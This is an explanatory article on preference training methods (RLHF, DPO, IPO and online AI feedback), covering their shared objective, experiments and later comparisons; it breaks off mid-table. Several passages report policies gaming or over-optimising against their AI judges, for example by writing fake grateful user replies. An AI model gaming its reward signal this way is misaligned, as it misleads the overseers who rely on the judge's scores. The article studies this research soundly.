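# Mathieu Blondel's papers on online AI feedback and decoding-time realignment in the debate over RLHF and DPO

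## What do RLHF and DPO share, and what makes training online or offline?

Mathieu Blondel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the last author of two papers from February 2024 on preference training, the stage at which developers train a language model that can already follow instructions to favour responses that people, or other models, judge to be better. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), dated 5 February, presents DeRa, a way to adjust how strongly a finished model is aligned without retraining it. Tianlin Liu is its first author, and it appeared in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Two days later, Guo, Zhang and colleagues posted a preprint, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), on OAIF, a method in which a second language model judges fresh responses during training. According to the preprint's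 contribution statement, Shangmin Guo proposed the idea, Biao Zhang ran the main experiments, and Johan Ferret and Blondel supervised the work and helped write the paper.

Both papers build on the same piece of mathematics, and so do most of the methods they compare themselves with.

### The shared objective

Preference training uses comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores individual responses. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. When an AI makes the comparisons, the procedure is called RLAIF. Direct alignment methods, the best known of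 which is direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and reinforcement learning and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

In this literature the model under training is the policy, π. For a prompt x it is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, normally one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

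E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and the average runs over responses drawn from the policy itself. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves towards responses that the reference model rarely gives. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy free to chase the score will find responses that score well and are bad. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

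This problem has an exact solution. Put the reward inside the logarithm, and the objective for one prompt turns into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so that distribution is the best policy:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalising constant, the sum of the numerator over every possible response. A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute this sum, so the formula describes the optimal policy but gives no practical way to sample from it.

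Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The better response's reward is 0.277 higher, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds by exp(0.277/0.1), or about 16, so the new odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 0.8. The penalty keeps the probability from rising to 1. Moving from 0.2 to 0.8 raises expected reward by 0.166 and adds a penalty of 0.083, for a net gain of 0.083. Moving to 1 would raise expected reward by 0.222 but add a penalty of 0.161, for a net gain of only 0.061. With β at 0.2, the odds grow only fourfold, and the two responses end up equally likely.

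### From the objective to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the same formula backwards. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The troublesome constant is still there. To remove it they turn to the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952 that RLHF already uses to train reward models. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that an annotator prefers response y_w to response y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

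P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0.277, as in the example, means that annotators pick the better response about 57% of the time. Now insert the rearranged formula for each of the two rewards. The term β · log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it appears in both and the subtraction cancels it. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Put the trainable policy π in place of π_opt, ask it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

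L = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

In the two-response example, the policy has multiplied the probability of the better response by 4 and divided that of the worse one by 4. The difference between the log-ratios is 2.77, and multiplying it by β gives the reward gap of 0.277. A policy that fits the comparisons has therefore reached the optimum of the RLHF objective without a reward model or sampling.

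Guo and colleagues also tested two relatives of DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO), introduced by Azar, Rowland and colleagues in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the difference between the log-ratios towards a fixed target, 1/(2β). Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), adapted to human preferences by Zhao, Joshi and colleagues in *SLiC-HF* (2023), uses a hinge loss that falls to zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. *SLiC-HF* measures that margin on the policy's own log-probabilities and adds a separate term to keep the model near its starting point. The version in the OAIF paper instead measures the margin relative to the reference model, as DPO does.

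### Why a shared optimum does not give equal results

RLHF and DPO are equivalent in the sense that they have the same optimal policy. Azar and colleagues explain that this requires Bradley-Terry to fit the preferences perfectly and the reward to be the true minimiser of its training loss. Both conditions are hard to meet with real data.

The KL penalty can fail when the labels for a pair all favor the same response. Bradley-Terry then requires an infinite reward gap, and the closed form gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of β. People rarely agree this completely, but such pairs are common in datasets because a pair often has a single label. Even with three labels on a pair that people split 80 to 20, all three will agree about half the time. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the worst of this by accident, because a trained reward model underfits and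 never reaches the infinite values, so the KL penalty keeps some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model to underfit. Azar and colleagues propose IPO's fixed target as a remedy. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, so a pair that always goes one way shifts the odds by a factor of at most about 148. They tested this on small bandit problems rather than on language models.

IPO maximises a response's chance of beating another response drawn from the distribution that produced the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses the solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference model and that sampling distribution. Changing the source of the responses can therefore move IPO's optimum. When Bradley-Terry holds, DPO's optimum stays the same, and better data only help the policy reach it.

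The other difficulty is coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those that the best policy would give. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a toy case with three possible responses in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the first beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for those two, so any policy that drops the second to zero minimises it. One such policy gives 0.1 to the first response and 0.9 to the third, which no annotator has seen. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a finite number, which leaves the third at zero.

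The example is open to two objections. A real language model gives every response some probability, and the derivation of DPO needs this because it divides by π_ref. The comparison in the example is also completely one-sided. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, address the second objection. They keep the uncovered third response but assume bounded rewards, and they grant DPO a policy whose implied rewards are accurate, up to a small average error, on the responses that the reference model does give. Slight underestimates on those two responses leave a little probability for the third, which makes the KL divergence infinite. In their view, the belief that DPO equals RLHF rests on the much stronger assumption that the implied reward is right for every prompt and every response. Fitting a model to samples only makes it accurate on average, in the region that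 the samples came from.

When the reference model does give every response some probability, the failure becomes a matter of degree. Song and colleagues' bound for DPO grows with the largest ratio π/π_ref that any policy could reach on any response. If a fifty-token response has probability one half per token under the reference model, its total probability is about 10^(−15), so the ratio can reach 10^15. The bound for RLHF considers only policies near the reference model, because RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, which limits how far the policy can drift. The guarantee for RLHF is therefore never worse and may be far better. Song and colleagues concede, however, that the ratio can be exponentially large even at a modest KL divergence, and that a reward model with unbounded scores would bring back the same failure. Their proof therefore assumes bounded rewards, which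 is reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise them.

### Online, offline, on-policy, off-policy

The argument for collecting responses during training is that a fixed dataset can't expand to cover the new responses the policy starts to generate. The terminology for this is imprecise, but an appendix to the OAIF paper defines it.

Guo and colleagues define training as online when the current policy generates the responses and a judge, which may be a person, a reward model or a prompted language model, compares them immediately. Training is offline when the responses and labels are fixed before it begins. The terms on-policy and off-policy describe only the responses. A batch is on-policy if the policy at that training step generated both responses in each pair, and off-policy otherwise.

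Data are on-policy only if they come from the current version of the model being trained. Suppose developers sample every response from the SFT model, collect labels, and run DPO on the result. The data are on-policy for the first update, but off-policy after that because the model has changed. Iterative DPO samples and labels new responses between rounds of training, so its data are on-policy at the start of each round and become off-policy as the round continues. Online training can in principle also be off-policy if it mixes stored pairs with fresh ones, but Guo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people seldom did this. In practice the two distinctions mostly coincide, and standard DPO is both offline and off-policy.

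This creates two gaps between the data and the policy. The first exists before training starts, because preference datasets often contain responses from another model, which can differ in length, style and content. The second grows during training, as each update moves the policy further from the initial model. Sampling the dataset from the SFT model closes the first gap but doesn't prevent the second.

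Guo and colleagues checked the initial gap directly. They took a dataset of text continuations written by GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, added responses from Google's much newer PaLM 2-S, and computed how probable GPT-2 Large found each kind. It gave clearly lower log-probabilities to the PaLM responses than to its own, both those annotators had preferred and those they had not. This direction is expected for two such different models, and the log-probability of a whole response also falls with its length, so any difference in length would affect the gap. The check did not measure the shift that grows during training.

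Zhao and colleagues had run into the initial gap a year earlier. They trained a summarisation model on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from several other models, and the length of its summaries kept growing and never settled. When they instead sampled candidates from their own SFT model and ranked them with a trained ranker, training converged. They suspected that the problem came from training on other models' summaries. The effect on quality was less clear. At its best checkpoint, the model trained directly on the human data beat the human-written summaries in 82.9% of cases. The versions trained on their own samples scored between 82.4% and 86.2%, and the highest scores came from runs that used the same ranker for training and evaluation.

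RLHF is online and on-policy in its reinforcement learning step because every response it scores is newly sampled from the current policy. However, developers usually train the reward model once, on response pairs from an earlier distribution, and then freeze it. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses less and less like those it learned from, and its errors on them go directly into the training signal. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model alongside the policy would fix this, but it would make the pipeline more complicated and expensive. Offline DPO uses neither new responses nor new judgments during training.

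## What did the online AI feedback paper show, and how much was due to the judge?

OAIF gives a direct alignment method new responses and new judgments at every training step. Guo and colleagues found that this beat offline DPO by a wide margin, and they credited the gain to online, on-policy training. But they also replaced human labels with those of a language model much larger than the policy, and their tests with smaller annotators show how much the result depended on that change.

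### Precursors and contemporaries

In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google found that RLAIF, which uses a language model's preferences in place of human ones, produced policies that did about as well as those trained on human preferences. Guo and colleagues borrowed the prompt format for their annotator from that work. RLAIF still needed a reward model and reinforcement learning.

Other researchers had added fresh responses to direct alignment, with a reward model as the judge. RSO, proposed by Tianqi Liu and colleagues in 2023, uses a reward model to accept or reject candidate responses so that the accepted ones resemble samples from the optimal policy. In Jing Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO, from the same year, a reward model labels pairs of the policy's own responses. Guo and colleagues compare the methods by whether they need a reward model, whether they generate responses on-policy,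 and whether the feedback is online. Offline DPO, IPO and SLiC need no reward model, but they don't generate responses on-policy or use online feedback. RSO and iterative DPO do both but need a reward model, while OAIF does both without one.

The comparison makes the older methods look more on-policy than they are. RSO isn't quite on-policy because it is meant to sample responses from the optimal policy rather than the current one, and iterative DPO's data go out of date within each round.

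Two other groups were working on similar ideas at the time. In January 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues described self-rewarding language models, in which the policy judges its own responses. In March Daniele Calandriello and colleagues studied an online version of IPO that used a trained preference model as the judge. OAIF can use any language model as its annotator, including one much stronger than the policy.

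### How OAIF works

At each step the current policy generates two responses to the same prompt. The annotator receives instructions, the prompt and both responses, and has to answer "1" or "2". Guo and colleagues use the probabilities it gives to those two answers. Language models tend to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers repeat the query with the order reversed and average the results. Suppose the annotator gives response A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, so A becomes the preferred response. An average of 0.99 would produce the same label, because the label records only which response was preferred.

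The labelled pair then goes into the ordinary DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. After the update, the changed policy generates the next pair.

In offline DPO the policy's parameters affect only the loss, but in OAIF they also affect which responses are sampled and therefore which one the annotator prefers. A full gradient would have to account for this, which would bring back the noisy estimates that make reinforcement learning difficult. Guo and colleagues simplify the gradient by not passing it through the sampling or the judging, and treat each pair as fixed data for that update. This keeps the training step as simple as in offline DPO. The extra computation comes from generating two responses and running the annotator twice.

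### What the experiments found

In most experiments, the policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and responding to dialogues from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness datasets. All three datasets contain human comparisons of existing responses. The offline methods trained on those comparisons, while OAIF used only the prompts. Three human raters then scored the trained models' responses from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

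| Task | Loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Mean score, online | Mean score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| TL;DR | IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR | SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

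The choice of loss made little difference once training was online. On TL;DR, the three online versions scored within 0.11 points of each other, while the offline versions differed by up to 0.53. In a four-way comparison on the same task, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and 26% of comparisons were ties.

Guo and colleagues also used Google's Gemini Pro to judge the models during training. Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply around step 3,500, which they attributed to overfitting. Online DPO overtook it after about 4,000 steps and kept improving. This drop doesn't explain the human ratings, because the raters saw responses from each method's best checkpoint.

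Changing the annotator's prompt changed the length of the policy's responses. On Helpfulness, they averaged about 120 tokens with the standard prompt, about 90 with a prompt for "helpful and short" responses, and about 40 with one for "helpful and very short" responses. RLHF would have needed new labels and a new reward model to make the same change. The shorter responses were also worse, with the human score falling from 4.08 to 3.72 and then to 3.26, barely above the SFT model's 3.19.

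Being able to change the annotator's prompt also helped to fix an early failure. In initial experiments, the policy learned to continue the conversation by writing a grateful reply from the user. Guo and colleagues stopped this by telling the annotator to treat such responses as unhelpful. A language model judge can evidently be gamed too, although this problem was easy to see and correct.

Length may explain some of OAIF's success. Its responses were significantly longer than those of the other methods, and both people and language models often favour longer answers. To check this, Guo and colleagues sorted each method's TL;DR responses into six groups by length and compared the average human scores. Online DPO scored higher than the other methods at similar lengths, so length probably doesn't account for the whole advantage, at least on summaries. The check is approximate because two models'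 responses in the same group may answer different prompts, and some prompts are easier than others.

### Separating the judge from the sampling

In these experiments, online DPO trained the model on its own responses, labelled by PaLM 2-L, while offline DPO trained it on fixed pairs of other models' responses, labelled by people. Relabelling the fixed pairs with PaLM 2-L for offline DPO, or having people label fresh pairs for online DPO, could have separated the effect of the responses from that of the labeller, but the paper reports neither comparison.

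To test the effect of annotator size, Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO on TL;DR with PaLM 2-XS and PaLM 2-S as annotators. They had Gemini Pro compare each resulting model with the same four models.

| Annotator | Wins against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
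| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

Only the annotator differed between rows; the sampling and the loss stayed the same. That change took online DPO from losing to offline DPO to beating it easily. On this task, fresh responses alone were not enough to beat human labels on old responses, and the headline result required the large annotator.

Fresh responses may still have helped. Human raters judged the model trained with the XS annotator more favorably than Gemini Pro did, giving it 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. Training with a judge no larger than the policy therefore nearly matched training on human labels. The result also varied by task. On Helpfulness, with the larger PaLM 2-S as the policy, the model trained with the XS annotator beat offline DPO in 59.44% of Gemini Pro's comparisons. With PaLM 2-L as the annotator, that share rose to 89.26%.

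Another experiment kept the sampling and the DPO loss but replaced PaLM 2-L with the reward model from RLAIF. The resulting policy outperformed RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons against ordinary OAIF. That reward model had also been trained on PaLM 2-L's preferences, so the weaker result came from condensing those preferences into a separate, frozen model. Guo and colleagues suspected that the reward model generalised poorly as the policy's responses changed. The experiment fits that explanation, but the reward model may instead have been a worse judge from the start.

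PaLM 2-L may not have given better labels than people did. It agreed with the human labels only 73.23% of the time on TL;DR, 69.11% on Helpfulness and 69.83% on Harmlessness, where guessing would give 50%. If the human labels are the standard, it was wrong on about three pairs in ten. But people disagree with each other and make mistakes, so some of its disagreements with them may have been improvements, and a single model is probably more consistent than a pool of annotators. Gemini Pro, the judge, agreed with people at about the same rate, 70.21% on average. Most of the annotator-size results against offline DPO have no human check, and one Google model may favor the same kinds of responses as another, which could bias those results.

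Guo and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the results don't cover unfamiliar requests. Apart from the one Helpfulness experiment, the policy was always PaLM 2-XS, and they expected good responses from larger models to be harder to tell apart. They also considered replacing the annotator with a live user, but visible changes in behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, far more than one person could judge.

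### A strong judge or a strong teacher?

If much of the gain comes from a stronger model's knowledge, fine-tuning on that model's responses may be a simpler way to pass it on. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, released in the same month as the OAIF preprint. Open-source developers often fine-tuned models on responses from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. Any improvement from GPT-4's feedback might only have made up for the weaker GPT-3.5 examples.

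The researchers compared AI feedback with fine-tuning alone, using the same prompts for both. For AI feedback, they fine-tuned a model on 10% of the prompts and used the rest for DPO, with GPT-4 or Claude as the judge that labeled the responses. For the alternative, they fine-tuned on all the prompts with responses written by the judge. They then measured win rates against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. AI feedback beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses, often by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on the judge's own responses matched or beat AI feedback for every base model they tried.

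Sharma and colleagues used fixed pairs, each with one response from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model, so their result isn't evidence against on-policy feedback. But it does suggest a baseline missing from the OAIF experiments, PaLM 2-XS fine-tuned directly on responses from PaLM 2-L. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much OAIF gained over simply imitating its annotator.

### Weak annotators, online and offline

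Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, come closer to the missing comparison of labels. They kept the response pairs fixed and changed the source of the labels. They first trained a small model, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, on human labels for 30% of a dataset and used it to label the remaining 70%. They then trained larger models on that 70%, with either the small model's labels or the human ones. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above that of its SFT starting point.

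Averaged over four Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, human labels gave 67.3% on Anthropic's dialogue data and 58.1% on TL;DR, while the small annotator's labels gave 68.1% and 58.7%. Weighting each pair in proportion to the annotator's confidence raised the AI-label averages to 73.1% and 63.4%. In the older OPT family, the unweighted AI labels lowered the TL;DR average from 55.2% to 50.0%. These results come from single runs, and the labels also determined which responses the SFT stage used. Still, they show that AI labels can match human ones without any new responses, which makes the change of labeller in the OAIF experiments harder to ignore.

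The same small annotator did worse online than offline. Afzali and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B generate new pairs during training, and the annotator labelled them with its confidence weights. The trained model's win rate against its starting model was 55.1% on the dialogue data and 46.2% on TL;DR, where it lost more often than it won. Offline training with the same annotator gave 61.3% and 56.6% in that comparison, and the main results list higher offline scores for a model of this size. With an external reward model as the judge, online DPO reached 85.3% and 66.9%.

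That external reward model also had half a billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift, because their annotator was trained only on the dataset's responses and the online ones were quite different. Retraining the annotator on the new responses would test this explanation, but they leave that to future work.

A related problem is that a model can be a poor judge of its own responses. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the SFT model judge responses sampled from the policy trained from it. They report that without extra training, most models that aren't large enough judge hardly better than chance. After the SFT model had learned to judge from human preference data, their version of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama scored 2.97 on TL;DR with an automatic scorer, compared with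 2.78 for RLHF and 2.24 for offline DPO. Their method also replaces the yes-or-no label with a strength of preference, so self-judgment alone may not explain the higher score.

### Scores, comparisons and written feedback

OAIF uses which of two responses the annotator prefers, but not how strongly. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI annotators agree with people more often when they score each response than when they compare the two directly. They tested ten models on up to three tasks. The higher-scored response matched the human label more often than the direct comparison did in all 28 cases with usable results, though the gap was sometimes tiny. On Helpfulness, GPT-4 matched the human label 73.81% of the time with scores and 73.67% with comparisons. On Harmlessness, the figures were 79.08% and 55.64%.

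Their method, DAR, samples several responses, scores them and trains the policy to imitate them, giving more weight to those that score above the prompt's average. A second weight discourages responses that the reference model would rarely give. They trained Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the annotator and had GPT-4-Turbo compare its responses with the reference model's.

| Method | Feedback | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
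|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Human preferences | 67.17% | 81.34% | 77.91% |
| Online DPO | AI preferences | 78.47% | 89.77% | 83.55% |
| PPO | AI scores | 65.87% | 72.86% | 82.19% |
| RLOO | AI scores | 80.23% | 88.33% | 84.59% |
| DAR | AI scores | 98.27% | 92.67% | 85.84% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO again, but the offline baseline again used human labels, so the comparison has the same flaw as the original. PPO fell below offline DPO on two of the three tasks, so online training doesn't guarantee an improvement. RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, used the same AI scores as DAR and finished close to online DPO. Better labels therefore explain little of DAR's lead in final win rate, and the training algorithm probably explains more. A later paper with the same first author, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues,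 2026), supports this. Adding a second KL penalty to PPO, towards the current policy, raised its win rate over the starting model on Helpfulness from 80.87% to 90.37%.

He and colleagues found that scores had other benefits. Reinforcement learning methods that used them needed three to five times fewer annotations than online training on preferences. Scores also seemed to reduce padding. On Helpfulness, the average response grew from 275 characters with offline DPO to 654 with online DPO, while RLOO achieved almost the same win rate as online DPO with an average of 379 characters. On Harmlessness, though, online DPO's responses were shorter than offline DPO's, at 45 characters compared with 115.

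Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, gave the judge still more to learn from. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert with limited time, and a copy of the policy model served as the everyday judge. Reinforcement learning against this weaker judge at first raised the scores the expert gave as well, but within a few hundred steps those scores began to fall because the policy was over-optimising against the judge.

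Stopping at the best point recovered 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's scores. Ye and Benton then periodically collected written expert feedback on the policy's latest responses and used it to update the judge. Putting the feedback into the judge's prompt recovered about 35% in both settings, which for research plans was no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Fine-tuning the judge on the feedback recovered about 80% for stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, and all of the improvement with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer.

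Fresh scores without the written reasoning did not have this effect. A story judge fine-tuned on the expert's scores alone matched the expert well after each update, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the percentages are rough. Still, every run used on-policy responses, and the policy over-optimised quickly unless the judge had learned from the expert's reasoning.

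## Why does offline DPO tend to do worse than online training?

The OAIF experiments changed the judge along with the responses, so they can't show why online training did better. Later researchers gave both kinds of training the same preference data or the same judge, and online training usually still did better. Some attribute this to the limited range of responses in a fixed dataset, and others to the lack of a separate judge.

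### The same preferences, used online and offline

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison at Google DeepMind. They used four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, relabelled all the response pairs with it, and treated its choices as the truth.

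The policies had 770 million parameters. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. For online training, a preference model of the same size first learned from those pairs and then labelled the policy's new responses, on which the policy trained with the same loss. Both methods therefore started from the same information. If anything, the offline labels were better, because they came straight from the golden model rather than from an imperfect copy of it.

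The golden model then compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model, which they used to measure how much each method had optimised the policy. Under both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy over-optimised. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, since the offline results came from a sweep over several settings and the online results from just one.

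Tang and colleagues point out that they used public datasets and no state-of-the-art models. Their budget also excludes computation, which online training needs more of.

### Does a fixed dataset cover too little?

An online run produces many more kinds of response than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run. Training offline on those pairs in their original order would repeat the run, so they shuffled the pairs, which kept the same range of responses. On most datasets, offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training. On Chat Arena, a partial exception, it came much closer to the online result.

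Coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap in their main experiments, but the result has limits. Lightly shuffling the data didn't hurt performance, and when they replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the winning response, training on the shuffled data roughly matched online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data also closed more of the gap on two of three tasks. Because IPO's optimum depends on where the responses come from, some of the effect of order may be specific to that loss.

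Better responses didn't help either. Tang and colleagues sampled both sides of each pair from the final online policy, which was far better than the SFT model, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Increasing the contrast by pairing responses from an early and a late online policy didn't help much. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. The original pairs were also hard to beat, probably because the SFT model had trained on those responses and could produce similar ones.

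*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, also found that DPO worked much better on EuroLLM-9B's own responses than on another model's. With responses from aya-3B, DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. The paper attributes the difference to the origin of the data rather than its quality, although aya-3B is a smaller model than EuroLLM-9B.

The theoretical case for coverage comes from Song and colleagues, whose bounds require much broader data for DPO than for RLHF. They also tested a remedy called HyPO, which runs DPO on fixed pairs but measures the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. HyPO beat DPO on TL;DR and on general chat benchmarks, and on TL;DR it also stayed closer to the reference model. Online sampling can therefore provide some of its benefit without new judgments.

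Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, but an online learner changes it during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues analyse that change in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). In their simplified model, every response has a fixed list of features, and the policy learns only the weight of each feature. Training runs in rounds, as in iterative DPO, rather than step by step, as in OAIF.

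Let C measure how poorly the current policy's responses cover those of the best policy. After a round with n pairs, the squared error in the weights is at most proportional to C/n. A smaller error puts the policy closer to the best one, which lowers C and makes the next batch more informative. If the batches are large enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. The error bound for an offline learner keeps the original C because the learner collects no new data.

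In the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² pairs to bring the error down to ε. For on-policy DPO, the factor multiplying C grows only with ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that factor is about 4.6, compared with 10,000 for methods limited to the starting policy's pairs.

On-policy DPO also needs about R²/ε² pairs however good the coverage is, where R limits the size of the weights, so those factors aren't the total numbers of pairs. Suppose R is 10 and ε is 0.01. If C is 1 million, offline DPO needs around 10 billion pairs and on-policy DPO needs several million. If C is only 10, on-policy DPO still needs about a million pairs, while the offline minimum is 100,000, so the bounds no longer show an advantage. The theory predicts a large benefit from fresh responses only when the starting policy covers the best policy badly.

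The proof assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the model can represent the best policy, and that coverage improves in a regular way as the trained policy approaches that policy. It also assumes that the annotator's labels follow the true preference probabilities. If they don't, the trained policy converges on the annotator's preferences instead.

Kim and colleagues also prove that well-designed offline data can provide much of the benefit of online training. When half the responses come from a fixed distribution chosen to cover every useful direction, two rounds are enough regardless of the initial coverage. Computing that distribution requires solving a separate problem for every prompt, so the result is more theoretical than practical for language models.

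Their experiments used the same judge for both kinds of training. On TL;DR, a reward model labelled pairs of responses from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The on-policy version trained for five rounds with new responses each time, and the offline version made five passes over the first round's pairs. The on-policy version kept improving, but the offline version levelled off early and declined after its first pass.

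The difference was smaller on general chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 31.97% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. Three offline passes raised it to 41.26% and three on-policy rounds to 45.44%, so offline training achieved more than two thirds of the on-policy gain. The on-policy version also used three times as many distinct labelled pairs, so its advantage could be due to fresher data, more data, or both.

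### Does the gain come from a separate judge?

Online methods usually train a reward or preference model first, while offline DPO uses the policy itself as the reward model. It's not obvious why a separate model should help, since it learns from the same comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy regardless of how much data there is or what it covers. The gap seen in practice must therefore come from at least one of these conditions failing.

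Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is often easier than writing one. Checking whether a summary keeps the main point, for example, takes a simpler rule than writing the summary. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule. Offline DPO has to search a much larger set of policies. They ran their experiments on TL;DR with Pythia models, using the DPO loss for both kinds of training. They also found evidence against several rival explanations, including better regularisation, though they say these could still contribute.

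In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested how much a separate judge contributes. They started a preference model and a DPO policy from the same Pythia checkpoint and trained both on the same pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses. Only the DPO policy could memorise labels that the researchers had flipped at random. This suggests that a policy used as a judge is more flexible than a separate preference model and so needs more data to find the real pattern.

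Their method, DP3O, uses a preference model to train a policy offline, without generating new responses. The preference model estimates how likely it is that the winning response in each fixed pair is better, and DP3O mixes that estimate with the original label. If the estimate is 0.7 and the two count equally, the training target is 0.85 instead of 1.

A larger reward model, used as a proxy for human preferences, compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's responses and with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the average win rate with clean training labels and with some labels flipped.

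| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
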